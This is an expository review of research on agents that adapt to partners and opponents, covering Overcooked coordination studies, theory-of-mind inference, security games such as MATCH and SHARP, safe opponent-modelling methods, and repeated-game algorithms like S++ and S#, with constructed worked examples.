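A single policy with a memory can adapt to its partner, but training does not always teach it to. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) that such a policy often settles into one way of playing that works tolerably well with everyone. They illustrate this with a 16-round game.

In each round, a speaker sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. The listener can guess the number or pass. A right guess gains 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing scores 0. The speaker can also pass. The listener then finds out the number. Each speaker has its own code. For example, one might use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another swaps B and C.

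The totals below show how much a listener can lose by not adapting. They come from a constructed example, not from the paper. In the example, all numbers and codes are equally likely, and speakers always send a signal, never make mistakes and never change their code.

| What the listener does | Average total with the two codes above | Average total with all 24 possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 0 | 0 |
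| Uses the best fixed rule | 8 | 0 |
| Learns the code during the game | 15 | 13 |

With two codes, a listener with a fixed rule can guess correctly after A and D, and breaks even after B and C. A learning listener passes the first time it gets B or C, and after that it knows the code. With 24 codes, any fixed guess is wrong three times out of four, so the best fixed rule is to pass every time. The learning listener passes the first time it gets each of three signals, then works out the fourth by elimination.

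As the number of codes rises from two to 24, the learning listener's lead over the best fixed rule grows from 7 points to 13. The listener also has the highest guaranteed score, because it guesses only when it is certain. This guarantee would fail with a speaker who sent signals at random, since the listener would lose half a point on average each time it guessed.

Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern. With few training partners, their adaptive agent did about as well as a single policy trained on all of them. As they added partners, the single policy had trouble adapting to the variety and fell behind. Its shortfall is a failure of training, not a limit on what one policy can do, because the learning listener in the table also follows a single policy.

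### How the agent chooses a specialist

In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues replace the single policy with several specialists and a method of choosing between them:

1. They train ten pairs of agents. Each agent gets small, random extra rewards for actions such as picking up a plate, which give it different habits.
2. They have members of different pairs cook together, and put pairs that work well together in the same group.
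3. They train one specialist for each group, as the best response to the average partner in it.
4. They train a neural network for each group to predict what a partner will do next, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. Another network learns to do this for all the groups.
5. During a game, the agent compares each group's predictions with those of the general network. It uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have been closest so far.

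For step 2, let J(A, B) be the score when the first cook comes from pair A and the second from pair B. The similarity of the two pairs is

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

If the two original pairs each score 200 and the two mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. A clustering algorithm uses these values to decide how many groups to form. In a large, open kitchen, it formed three groups.

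The general network was trained on every kind of partner, so its predictions should move towards those for the right group as it processes the current partner's actions. Ni and colleagues call this theory of mind because the networks predict intentions, but in training, a partner's "intention" is the next thing it does with an object. The networks do not represent false beliefs, biases or lack of skill, so they are closer to a black-box model than to the theory-of-mind inference described earlier. The training also assumes that partners never change their minds halfway through a task or do something by accident, which excludes many of the ways people are suboptimal.

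### Results with new simulated partners

The researchers tested the agent with ten new trained agents, in the five original kitchens and two others. No people took part. When both cooks could see the whole kitchen, the agent did at least as well as the single policy in six of the seven. When they could see only part of it, scores were lower, but the agent matched or beat the single policy in all seven.

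In Counter Circuit, the hardest kitchen, Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested the agents with 25 new partners. Both agents scored higher after training with more partners, but the adaptive agent improved more.

The comparison may slightly favour the specialists. The paper lists 40 million training steps for a best-response agent. If each specialist received that many, three specialists together would have had three times as much training as the single policy.

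The agent generally chose better when it used more of the game so far, up to all 400 steps. This supports drawing on more interactions, at least when the partner's habits never change, but old evidence could be misleading if they do. The agent also starts every game with a randomly chosen specialist, so earlier games with the same person would not prepare it for the next one.

The single policy in these tests was trained for the average partner, so the study does not show whether choosing a specialist works better than a strategy designed for the worst case.

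### Inference with human partners

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) tested inference with people more directly in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*. They built two cooking agents that planned in the same way, but only one inferred which job its partner was heading for, using Bayes' rule after each step the partner took. If both cooks seemed to be heading for the same job and the partner was closer, this agent left the job to the partner.

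The study had 111 participants. Twenty-seven played with the agent that did not infer, 28 with the one that did, and the other 56 in human pairs. Everyone played 500 steps in each of five kitchens. A soup was worth 150 points if the players served it as soon as the order appeared, and one point less for every step of delay. People who played with the inferring agent scored 121.8 points more per kitchen than those who played with the non-inferring agent (95% confidence interval 69.7 to 173.9). Human pairs scored highest.

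Inference helped most in kitchens with long walks between jobs, where the cooks waste more time if they both go for the same job. Its relative advantage was smaller in kitchens where the cooks were better placed for different jobs.

This is good evidence that even simple inference can help from the first game. However, the agent considered only the partner's latest step and gave every job the same starting probability each time. It did not accumulate information about the person over the five games, so the study does not test whether inference improves with experience.

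A study with a language model found no such gain. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a burger-cooking agent with GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In one version, the model also wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans every 75 steps and used it to adjust the agent's behaviour.

The analysis covered 68 people, who each played three games of 500 steps with each version. Some could exchange messages with the agent, some could only send or only receive them, and some could do neither. The researchers took each person's best score with each version and found no significant difference between the versions. When neither side could send messages, these scores averaged 180.8 with the descriptions and 177.2 without the descriptions. When only the person could send messages, the averages were 168.5 with the descriptions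 and 175.6 without.

In an earlier test with a rule-based partner, the descriptions raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. The results may differ because people, unlike the rule-based partner, can adapt to an agent that does not understand them. Using each person's best score also hides any improvement from the first game to the third. The language model is now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much current models would gain from describing their partners.

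### A good score without much teamwork

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues felt that the agent with the descriptions understood them better, although their scores did not change. Many mentioned judging this by whether the agent's actions fitted in with their own. Most sent less than one message per game, because messaging distracted them from cooking.

Strouse and colleagues also found that scores did not always match people's preferences. People delivered about as many soups with an agent trained on human data as with one trained in a group of other agents, but they clearly preferred the agent trained on human data.

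Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, instead measure how much the cooks rely on each other. They call two actions interdependent if one cook's action makes the other's later action possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a soup they serve and they don't just pass it back and forth.

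The study tested Fictitious Co-Play and three later methods, all of which train a single policy with varied partners. It had 36 student participants, including five in a pilot. The table gives averages for games with people. Cooperation was optional in Counter Circuit and necessary in Forced Coordination.

| Agent | Score in Counter Circuit | Constructive interdependencies in Counter Circuit | Score in Forced Coordination | Constructive interdependencies in Forced Coordination |
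|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

In Forced Coordination, a team's score correlated strongly (0.81) with how much the cooks relied on each other. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. A team could do well there even if the two cooks mostly worked separately or the person did most of the work.

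In Counter Circuit, people often put items on the counter that the agents could have used, and the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of them. In Forced Coordination, they ignored 37–41%. Some of these items may not have been offers of help, because the measure counts any item the other cook could have picked up. Working separately is also not necessarily a problem if it produces enough soup.

A test with a programmed partner shows more clearly that the agents could fail to cooperate. The partner stayed on one side of the Counter Circuit kitchen and kept passing onions over the counter, which works well if the other cook uses them. The Fictitious Co-Play and HSP agents never used them and scored 0, though they had scored 60 and 120 in the same kitchen with copies of themselves. So an agent that does well with its training partners may still be useless to a competent person with an unfamiliar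 habit.

Biswas and colleagues then gave agents an additional reward during training for constructive interdependence. The agents relied on their partners more, and their cooking scores stayed about the same. The researchers call this result preliminary and did not report testing the new agents with people.

### A few minutes with each partner

In most of these studies, people spent only a short time with each agent.

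| Study | Time with the same agent |
|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Five games of 400 steps, each in a different kitchen |
| Strouse and colleagues | Some of 20 one-minute games, with several agents in random order |
| Lim and colleagues | Five games of 500 steps, each in a different kitchen |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three games of 500 steps |

At Strouse and colleagues' speed of 300 steps per minute, five games of 400 steps would last less than seven minutes. Later studies often follow the same pattern. Participants in *CooT* (2025) played seven games with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), the partner in each round followed one of nine policies, in random order.

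This is a reasonable way to test how an agent copes with strangers, and it lets each person compare several agents. But it gives the agent and the person little chance to learn about each other. A rigid agent might become easier to work with once its partner knows its habits. An agent that keeps adapting to the person could be harder to get used to, or it could keep improving as it learned. These experiments were too short to show what would happen over weeks of playing together.

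## Experiments with people over repeated rounds of security games

The people in these experiments play opponents rather than partners: attackers or poachers who gain when the agent's plan fails. The experiments still matter for partners because they directly test methods that model people's mistakes against *robust optimisation*, which limits the damage from mistakes without predicting how often people will make them. Hundreds of people took part, and one study followed the same participants for several weeks.

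### A game of guards and gates

In a security game, a defender has fewer guards than targets to protect. The defender decides how likely each target is to have a guard. The attacker picks one target to attack, knowing these probabilities but not where the guards will be on the day.

In this constructed example, one guard protects two gates. If an attack on gate A succeeds, the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 4. If an attack on gate B succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 10. If the guard is at the attacked gate, both get 0. The table shows the defender's average payoff under four plans.

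| How the defender plans | Chance that the guard is at A | Payoff if the attacker picks A | Payoff if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the attacker never makes a mistake | 71% | −1.1 | −7.1 |
| Quantal response with β = 2 | 59% | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| MATCH with a cap of 1 | 50% | −2 | −5 |
| Maximin | 29% | −2.9 | −2.9 |

A defender who expects the attacker to make no mistakes makes A only slightly better than B for the attacker. An attacker who picks B then gives up almost nothing, but the defender loses 6 points. Maximin removes this danger by making both attacks equally bad for the defender.

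Game theorists call noisily rational choice *quantal response*. A defender who uses this model estimates β from people's earlier choices and adopts the plan with the best average payoff. If the defender in the example estimates that β is 2, they expect the attacker to pick B only 3% of the time and expect to lose 1.8 on average. If the true β is 0.76, the attacker picks B 21% of the time and the defender loses 2.5 on average.

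MATCH, a robust method, makes no prediction about how often people go wrong. It plans for an attacker who picks the best target, but caps what any other choice can cost the defender:

D(best) − D(i) ≤ k · [A(best) − A(i)]

D and A are the average payoffs of the defender and the attacker, "best" is the attacker's best target, i is any other target, and k is the cap. In the example, an attacker who picks target B instead of target A loses 3 points. The defender also loses 3, the most that a cap of 1 allows. With k = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as maximin. With a very large k, it plans for an attacker who never makes mistakes.

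### The robust method wins, then loses

Pita, John and colleagues introduced MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). They tested it in a game with eight gates and three guards. Participants saw the probability of a guard at each gate and what both sides stood to gain or lose there, and they could earn extra money by scoring points. A two-page summary reports 253 people and 5,956 games, and the full paper reports 363 people and 8,823 games.

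In 100 new settings, each with different payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. The researchers left the cap at 1 without tuning it.

Quantal response did badly partly because it predicted people's choices poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 settings. The researchers then chose 15 of the settings that MATCH had won and fitted β separately to the choices people had made in each, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. Even when quantal response used these values, MATCH won significantly in eight settings and lost in none. The choice of settings favoured MATCH, but fitting β to each one gave quantal response an advantage that a defender in a new setting would not have.

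A year later, a better model of choice reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the random element of quantal response but changed what people were trying to maximise. Instead of calculating an average payoff, people in this model score each target with a weighted sum:

score = w<sub>1</sub> · (chance of a guard) + w<sub>2</sub> · (reward) + w<sub>3</sub> · (penalty)

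The probability of picking a target is proportional to e<sup>score</sup>. The researchers fitted the weights to choices by 33 people and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance that a target is guarded from 30% to 40% deters people as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. The researchers calculated that this *subjective-utility* version fitted people's choices in 51% of the 100 settings from the 2012 study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

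The model is a limited form of theory-of-mind inference. The defender already knows what attackers can gain and estimates only how they weigh the options. The model also describes people in general, because the researchers did not have enough data to fit one to each person.

In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row of the table covers 22 settings.

| Participants and version of MATCH | Subjective-utility model significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
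|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, original MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online participants, MATCH with the new model and a tuned cap | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, original MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online participants in a larger game, original MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The larger game after refitting the weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 5 to 3 result is the fairest comparison of the two approaches because MATCH measured the attacker's losses with the new scores and the researchers used the new model to choose MATCH's cap. With only one of these changes, MATCH lost by 8 to 2. Much of the original lead therefore came from a better description of how people choose, which a robust method can use too.

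The 27 intelligence experts made choices closer to the rational ones than the online participants did. The defender's model still used weights from online participants, which may be why its lead was smaller. In the larger game, which had 24 targets and nine guards, the model led by 8 to 3 with its old weights and by 11 to 1 after the researchers refitted them to 388 choices from that game.

The researchers deliberately picked settings in which the competing methods produced different plans, so the counts do not show how often the choice of method would matter in practice. Each participant played many games, but the defender did not revise its plan in response to that person's choices, so the 2012 and 2013 studies in effect compare how the two approaches perform against someone the defender is meeting for the first time.

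### Five rounds with the same people

*A Game of Thrones* (2015), by Kar, Fang and colleagues, provides the main evidence on repeated play. Participants played poachers in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger on any given day. A map showed the animals in each cell and the chance of meeting a ranger there. In each round, participants chose one cell to set a snare in. If the snare worked, the poacher gained more in cells with more animals and less in cells further away, and the defender lost one point for each animal in the cell.

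The researchers tested five methods in four parks, with different participants for each combination. On average, 38 people per combination completed all five rounds, which took a little over two weeks. Every defender used maximin in round one, because there were no data yet. One group of defenders kept using it, while the others fitted a model to the choices so far and made a new plan before each round.

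Three of the models were versions of the subjective-utility model. The simplest used one set of weights for everyone. Another estimated separate weights for each attack, to allow for differences between people. The third was built for the worst of its estimated sets of weights, so it combined inference with worst-case design. SHARP was the researchers' new model. The results for all four parks come from the paper and from *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation*, a thesis by Kar (2017).

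| Method | Round two, compared with maximin | Later rounds, compared with maximin | Total after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Worse | Better from round three in three parks, and from round four in the other | Ahead in one park |
| Worst case over several sets of weights | Worse | Better in rounds four and five in three parks | Behind in all four |
| Separate weights for each attack | Worse | The weakest method overall | Behind in all four |
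| SHARP | Better | Better | Ahead in all four |

In one park, the model with a single set of weights averaged −5.26 in round two, compared with −0.18 for maximin. Closing that gap in the three remaining rounds required beating maximin by about 1.7 points per round. The model beat maximin in the last two rounds, but not by enough. In the park where it did recover, it needed all five rounds. As in the earlier calculation for partners with fixed habits, inference took longer to lead in total score than to win a single round.

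Kar and colleagues give several reasons to care about early losses. A round can last for months, and later success doesn't bring back the animals that poachers have killed. Rangers may also stop trusting a system that starts badly. And a park can change, for example when a company builds an oil refinery. The defender may then have to start learning again after four or five rounds, in which case a method that needs five rounds to recover from its early losses would never get far ahead.

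### Why the learned models did so badly in round two

All participants faced a maximin plan in round one, so they encountered only a narrow range of ranger probabilities. Kar and colleagues argue that this, rather than a shortage of data, caused the losses in round two. Another thousand people facing the same plan would still have given the defender no direct evidence of what people do when a rich cell has much less protection. The new plans relied on the model's predictions for such cases.

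In rounds three to five, participants saw a wider range of probabilities. The model with one set of weights did much better in rounds four and five, which fits this explanation. But the number of recorded choices grew at the same time, so the improvement alone doesn't show which change caused it.

Data from the first round could be misleading. When the researchers fitted the 2013 model, an early version, to the choices of 48 people, the weight for rangers was positive and the weight for reward was negative, as if poachers liked rangers and disliked animals. The maximin plan probably contributed to this because it sends more rangers to cells with more animals, which makes it hard to tell how people respond to each.

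Kar and colleagues prove that if the weight for rangers is positive, the model's best plan is to put the rangers in fixed places. Poachers would then know that 16 of the 25 cells were unprotected. The researchers tested such a plan on 48 people. The defender averaged −4.75 in a single round, which was worse than the five-round total of any of the five main methods in the same park.

The researchers corrected this model by adding a curve for how people perceive probabilities. The fitted curves are S-shaped, which means people treat low and medium probabilities as lower than they are and high ones as higher. With one set of fitted values, a 25% chance of a ranger counts as about 14%, and a 60% chance as about 85%. *Prospect theory*, the best-known psychological account of risky choices, predicts the opposite pattern. All the learned models in the table included this correction, but it did not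 prevent the losses in round two.

Learning without a model of people did badly too. Kar tested a trial-and-error method that raised protection where rangers would have stopped the most attacks in the previous round. A cell with six animals and seven attacks got a ranger 49% of the time. The richest cell had ten animals but got a ranger only 37% of the time, because it had just one attack. The method did not account for the possibility that poachers had avoided the richest cell because of its rangers. In the one round Kar tested, the defender averaged −4.14.

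### How SHARP avoided the loss

SHARP starts with the same weighted sum and S-shaped curve, then adjusts its predictions to allow for what happened to earlier attacks:

1. For each type of cell, subtract the number of failed attacks in a round from the number of successful ones, and divide by the total. The result lies between −1 and 1. Average it over the rounds so far.
2. If poachers have not encountered a type of cell, estimate its value from the five most similar types, giving the closest ones more weight.
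3. Make cells with a positive value more attractive in the model, and cells with a negative value less attractive.
4. Multiply the size of this adjustment by a trust factor, 1/(N − r), where N is the total number of rounds and r is the number completed.

In a five-round game, the trust factor is one quarter after the first round, then one third, one half and finally 1. In one example from the paper, every attack on one type of cell had succeeded. With a trust factor of one quarter, that cell's score rose from −0.29 to 0.855. Under the choice formula, this increase makes an attack there about three times as likely, relative to a cell whose score has not changed.

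In the park where the simplest model averaged −5.26 in round two, SHARP averaged −0.1, slightly better than maximin. The researchers also tested a version that fully trusted the record of successes and failures from the start. It did better than the model with one set of weights but worse than SHARP. Since SHARP with a trust factor of 0 would be identical to the model with one set of weights, these results show that a small early adjustment worked better than none or a full one.

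The trust factor depends on the round number rather than the range of situations people have faced, so a defender who kept repeating one plan would still become more trusting. It also requires a known number of rounds, which few collaborations have.

People responded to success and failure in the way SHARP assumes. On average, 75% of those who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. This could be because some people had better favourite cells, so Kar ran a further experiment in which the researchers decided whether attacks succeeded. Everyone faced the same maximin plan twice. In the group whose attacks all succeeded, 96% chose the same or a similar cell again, compared with 36% in the group whose attacks all failed.

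The researchers found this pattern among participants who had faced the other methods, and built SHARP around it. They then tested SHARP on new people, but in the same game and parks. The older models did not have that advantage, so SHARP's lead might be smaller in a different game.

An extended version of the study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), added a test with 33 wildlife security experts in Indonesia. They played four rounds against a defender that used maximin in the first round and SHARP in the rest. The defender did best in round two, because 96% of the experts who had succeeded in round one returned to similar cells. Its payoff fell in round three. According to Kar, the experts had by then noticed that the defender was adapting and changed their own choices. The defender's payoff remained high, but no group of experts faced maximin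 throughout, so the test does not show how much better SHARP did than maximin.

### From opponents to partners

Maximin is probably more competitive in security games than in teamwork. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a perfectly rational attacker does whatever is worst for the defender, and maximin is the best possible plan. The poaching game is close to this case. In teamwork, a typical partner is far better than the worst possible one, and preparing for the worst can rule out most of the benefit of cooperation, as it does in the matching game with ten actions.

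MATCH would also work differently with a partner. Pita and colleagues varied how closely the two sides' payoffs agreed, but tested no new settings in which they were positively related. Suppose an agent and a person share the same payoff. Any mistake by the person then costs both of them the same amount, so a cap of 1 changes nothing, and the agent plans for a partner who never makes mistakes. If k is less than 1, the formula makes the agent maximise

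k · (payoff if the partner chooses best) + (1 − k) · (payoff if the partner chooses worst)

A designer would therefore have to decide how much weight to give the worst choice. A cap of 1 worked against attackers, but that result doesn't help with this decision.

An agent's early wrong guesses about a person will probably do less harm when that person is a partner. A poacher who sees a rich cell left unprotected benefits from the defender's wrong guess, while a person who sees a robot fetching the wrong ingredients has a reason to correct it. Partners also usually want the agent to understand them and may act in ways that make their goals clear, whereas the Indonesian experts had a reason to become harder to predict. But a partner can only correct mistakes they notice, and may still give up on the robot after a bad start.

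The problem of narrow data carries over to robots that help people, because it does not depend on what the person wants. A kitchen robot that only washes up gets little evidence of how its partner would respond to other kinds of help. If it starts with a safe policy and switches to inference once it seems to have enough data, it may still do badly when it switches. Three of the four learned models in the poaching game started this way and did badly as soon as they switched. But a robot can ask its partner questions or try small variations while little is at stake, which is much harder to do with poachers.

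People probably also tend to repeat what has worked when they are working with an assistant. A defender needs only to predict the person's next choice, but an assistant also needs to know whether the person would be better off choosing something else. Otherwise, it may make the same mistake as the robot that kept cooking an old favourite.

The number of rounds is the result that transfers least well to other settings. The defender learned from a whole group, so by round five its model drew on about 150 choices by some 38 people. A robot that cooks with one person and sees one choice each evening would have only four choices to learn from by the fifth evening.

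## Agents that infer and also limit their losses

SHARP avoided early losses in the poaching game by giving little weight to its first data. Other agents act on a full model of the other player from the start but limit how much they can lose if that model is wrong.

### A limit on the cost of a wrong guess

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy *ε-safe* if its average payoff is never more than ε below the maximin payoff, whatever the other player does. Their agent considers only ε-safe strategies and picks the one that does best against its model of the other player.

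In the kitchen example, washing up guarantees 6. Suppose the robot's model classifies the person as a recipe cook. Laying out the recipe's ingredients earns 10 if the model is right, but may earn 0 if it is wrong. With ε = 1, the robot can lay out the ingredients with probability one sixth each evening and otherwise wash up.

| Permitted loss ε | Chance of laying out the ingredients | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff if it is wrong |
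|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The robot can gain two thirds of a point for every point it risks, so for any ε, the risk is worth taking on average only if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

A fixed ε would leave the robot too cautious with people it understands and losing points every evening with those it doesn't. McCracken and Bowling therefore update it after each round:

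new ε = old ε + D/t + (payoff in the last round − safe payoff)

Here t is the number of the coming round, and D is the largest possible loss below the safe payoff, 6 in the kitchen. The payoff is the average the robot's strategy earns, given what the other player did. The starting value of ε is D, so the robot can follow its model completely on the first evening.

If the person is a learner, who wants to do every step alone, the robot earns 0 on the first evening and ε falls to 6 + 3 − 6 = 3. The robot then lays out the ingredients with probability 1/2 on the second evening, 1/3 on the third, and so on. Over 100 evenings it earns about 31 points less than it would by washing up, while a robot without the limit would earn 600 less. If the person is a recipe cook, ε rises to 13 after the first evening and no longer restricts the robot.

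Past success can make the limit slow to respond when a person changes. Suppose the recipe cook decides after ten evenings to do everything alone, and the robot's model doesn't reflect the change. The robot has built up such a large ε that it could go ten more evenings without earning anything before the limit takes effect. Like Powers and Shoham's algorithm, the method also works only if the robot can work out its payoffs.

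McCracken and Bowling tested the method in rock-paper-scissors, using 24 programs that modelled their opponents and no human players. In each tournament, a program played 1,000 games against every other program and against one that moved at random. The limit significantly improved the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. The weakest program's total rose from −19,674 to 101, while the strongest program's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. In matches that a program was already winning, the limit lowered its score by about 4.5 points on average, a loss that McCracken and Bowling compare to an insurance premium.

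The long-run guarantee holds even if the other player adapts, but it covers only the safe payoff. If the robot makes one wrong move with a partner who punishes it forever, it is still guaranteed the safe payoff but loses the chance to cooperate. McCracken and Bowling add that the guarantee fails in tasks where an action changes the situation for later rounds, such as when a robot uses the last onions.

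### Restricted responses

Finding the best ε-safe strategy in a large game is hard. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, therefore solve a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. They call the agent's strategy in this game a *restricted Nash response*. At p = 0 the agent plays a safe equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model. They prove that for any p above 0, no other strategy with the same maximum loss does better against the model.

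They tested the method in two-player poker against opponents that included A60, a weak program. The table shows winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs, including A60 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 |

The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the possible winnings from A60. But the best response lost to all seven other programs, by 305 to 701 per hand, while the restricted response never lost by more than 45.

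The researchers also built players that chose among four prepared strategies during 1,000-hand matches. Against two unfamiliar programs, the player with restricted responses did better than the equilibrium strategy, while the player with best responses did poorly. Again, no people took part, and the researchers typically built each model from five million observed hands. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) continues this work with restricted responses that depend on the agent's confidence in its model during play.

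These methods need changes before they can protect an agent from a partner's mistakes. The restricted Nash response was developed for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends it to other games by assuming that each of the other players either follows the agent's model or plays a best response. Like MATCH, this doesn't protect against mistakes by a partner with the same goal, because that partner's best response would be to help.

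### Wider predictions after a surprise

A robot that moves near people can limit its losses by lowering its confidence in its predictions when someone stops behaving as expected. Roboticists call this *confidence-aware prediction*. The robot uses β, the reliability parameter in noisily rational choice, to measure how well its model currently explains the person's behavior. When the person does something surprising, the robot lowers its estimate of β and spreads its predictions over more possible movements.

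In this constructed example, a robot predicts that a person will walk straight ahead to a table. At each step, the person can go straight, left or right, and the robot's model assigns these moves values of 1, 0 and 0. The model gives β a 90% chance of being 3, in which case the person goes straight 91% of the time, and a 10% chance of being 0, in which case all three directions are equally likely.

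At first, the robot predicts a 7% chance that the person will step left. After one step to the left, it predicts a 17% chance of another, and after two it predicts 29%. If the robot avoids any space that the person has more than a 10% chance of entering, it starts keeping clear of the left side after the first step, without having to infer why the person turned.

If the person becomes predictable again, the robot's confidence recovers and it can use more of the room. But in a crowd, wider predictions can leave the robot with no path it considers safe, which is called the freezing robot problem. The method detects only surprising behaviour, so it would not stop the kitchen robot from mistaking a learner for a recipe cook.

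### Switching when an assumption fails

An agent can also prepare several ways of behaving and keep checking whether the assumptions behind each one still hold. Pedersen and Crandall, in *AlegAATr the Bandit* (2023), describe an agent that does this in four steps:

1. The designers list the assumptions on which each behaviour depends. Cooperating, for example, assumes that the partner wants to cooperate and won't take advantage of the agent.
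2. During the task, small programs score how well each assumption is holding, from 0 to 1.
3. A model trained on earlier successes and failures uses these scores to correct the payoff that each behaviour expects.
4. The agent uses the behaviour with the highest corrected payoff.

Suppose an agent expects to earn 60 per round by cooperating and 20 by defecting. If its partner has stopped cooperating, the trained model might multiply the 60 by 0.2. Cooperation would then be worth only 12, so the agent would defect.

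AlegAATr had six behaviours for repeated games. One was the maximin strategy, which assumes that the partner is trying to minimise the agent's payoff. Others involved cooperating, punishing defection or trying to bully the partner into a worse deal. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, AlegAATr cooperated at first, tried bullying after about six rounds, and went back to cooperating when the copy retaliated. When another partner switched from constant defection to conditional cooperation in round 11, AlegAATr began to cooperate almost immediately.

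Across three kinds of 20-round game, all played between programs, AlegAATr earned significantly more than each of three other algorithms. In training, its partners used the same six behaviours, switched between them or were partly trained versions of AlegAATr, so it may judge people less accurately. Pedersen and Crandall report that it also matched or beat the best existing methods in teamwork with unfamiliar agents and in a task where a robot and a person pick and place objects.

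### Twenty-five algorithms and a way to talk

One of the algorithms AlegAATr beat was S++, which had won a large comparison in 2018. For that comparison, researchers paired 25 algorithms with each other in repeated two-player games with two actions per player, where the players' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. Games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and the researchers used six measures, including average payoff, how well each algorithm would survive in a changing population, and its worst-case (lowest relative) score.

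S++ was the only algorithm that ranked among the best on every measure at every game length. Tit-for-tat and similar simple rules worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the full set of games. They did especially badly in long games because they didn't adapt enough. Algorithms designed to minimise regret also did poorly.

The version of S++ that later played with people chose among 13 strategies. Five offer the partner a deal and, if the partner breaks it, punish the partner until it has gained nothing from doing so. Another five follow the same deals without punishment. The rest include the maximin strategy and a method that learns the partner's behaviour from experience. S++ keeps a target payoff and considers only strategies that might reach it. It uses one of these for several rounds, then adjusts the target according to what it earned. If the partner is difficult, the target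 therefore falls, and S++ can then consider the maximin strategy.

These results support combining learned and safe strategies, but they don't show how much the maximin strategy contributed to the worst-case score. S++ did much worse with people. In four repeated games, S++ and its human partners both followed the fair cooperative solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently in these games either.

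The researchers then let S++ exchange messages with its partner from a fixed list, and called the new version S#. S# could propose a deal, threaten to punish a partner who broke it, and say when it had forgiven them. It could also use the partner's proposals to choose its strategy, but it gave less weight to proposals from partners who didn't keep to them.

Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, which used three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with each other or with S#. Pairs of S# players cooperated most, largely because people broke a working deal or failed to do what they had said they would more often than S# did. Many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was S# or a person.

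The messages helped each side predict the other. S# already had the strategies it needed to cooperate, but without messages its human partners had to infer what it was offering from its moves.

### When people change during the work

A robot that follows a person's habits too closely may miss the chance to show them a better way to work. Roboticists study this problem as *mutual adaptation*, in which the robot estimates how willing the person is to change and the person responds to the robot.

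In this constructed example, a robot and a person carry tables through a door. Each trip earns 6 if they do it the person's way and 10 if they do it a better way that only the robot prefers. If they try different ways, they earn 0. After each failed trip, an adaptable person switches to the robot's way with probability 0.5. With at least five trips to make, the robot earns more on average by insisting on its way than by giving in. If the probability of switching is only 0.1, insisting is better only with at least 23 trips.

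Suppose half of all people are adaptable and the other half never switch. A robot can try its own way and give up after three failures, when there is only an 11% chance that the person is adaptable. Over 20 trips, a robot that does this scores an average of 138 points, compared with 120 for always giving in. With someone who never switches, it scores 18 points less than if it had always given in. The robot uses inference to decide when to stop, and the fixed number of attempts limits its loss.

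People may also use different strategies with a machine than with another person. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people played the prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, a language model from December 2025, and another 54 played with each other. Everyone played seven games, averaging about five rounds each. The chatbot had no memory of earlier games.

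Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not exchange messages with the chatbot. This rose to 84% when they could chat before each game and 85% when they could chat before every round. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Partner and messages | Games 1–3 | Games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no messages | 34% | 52% |
| Chatbot, one chat before each game | 79% | 83% |
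| Chatbot, a chat before every round | 83% | 82% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 65% | 70% |

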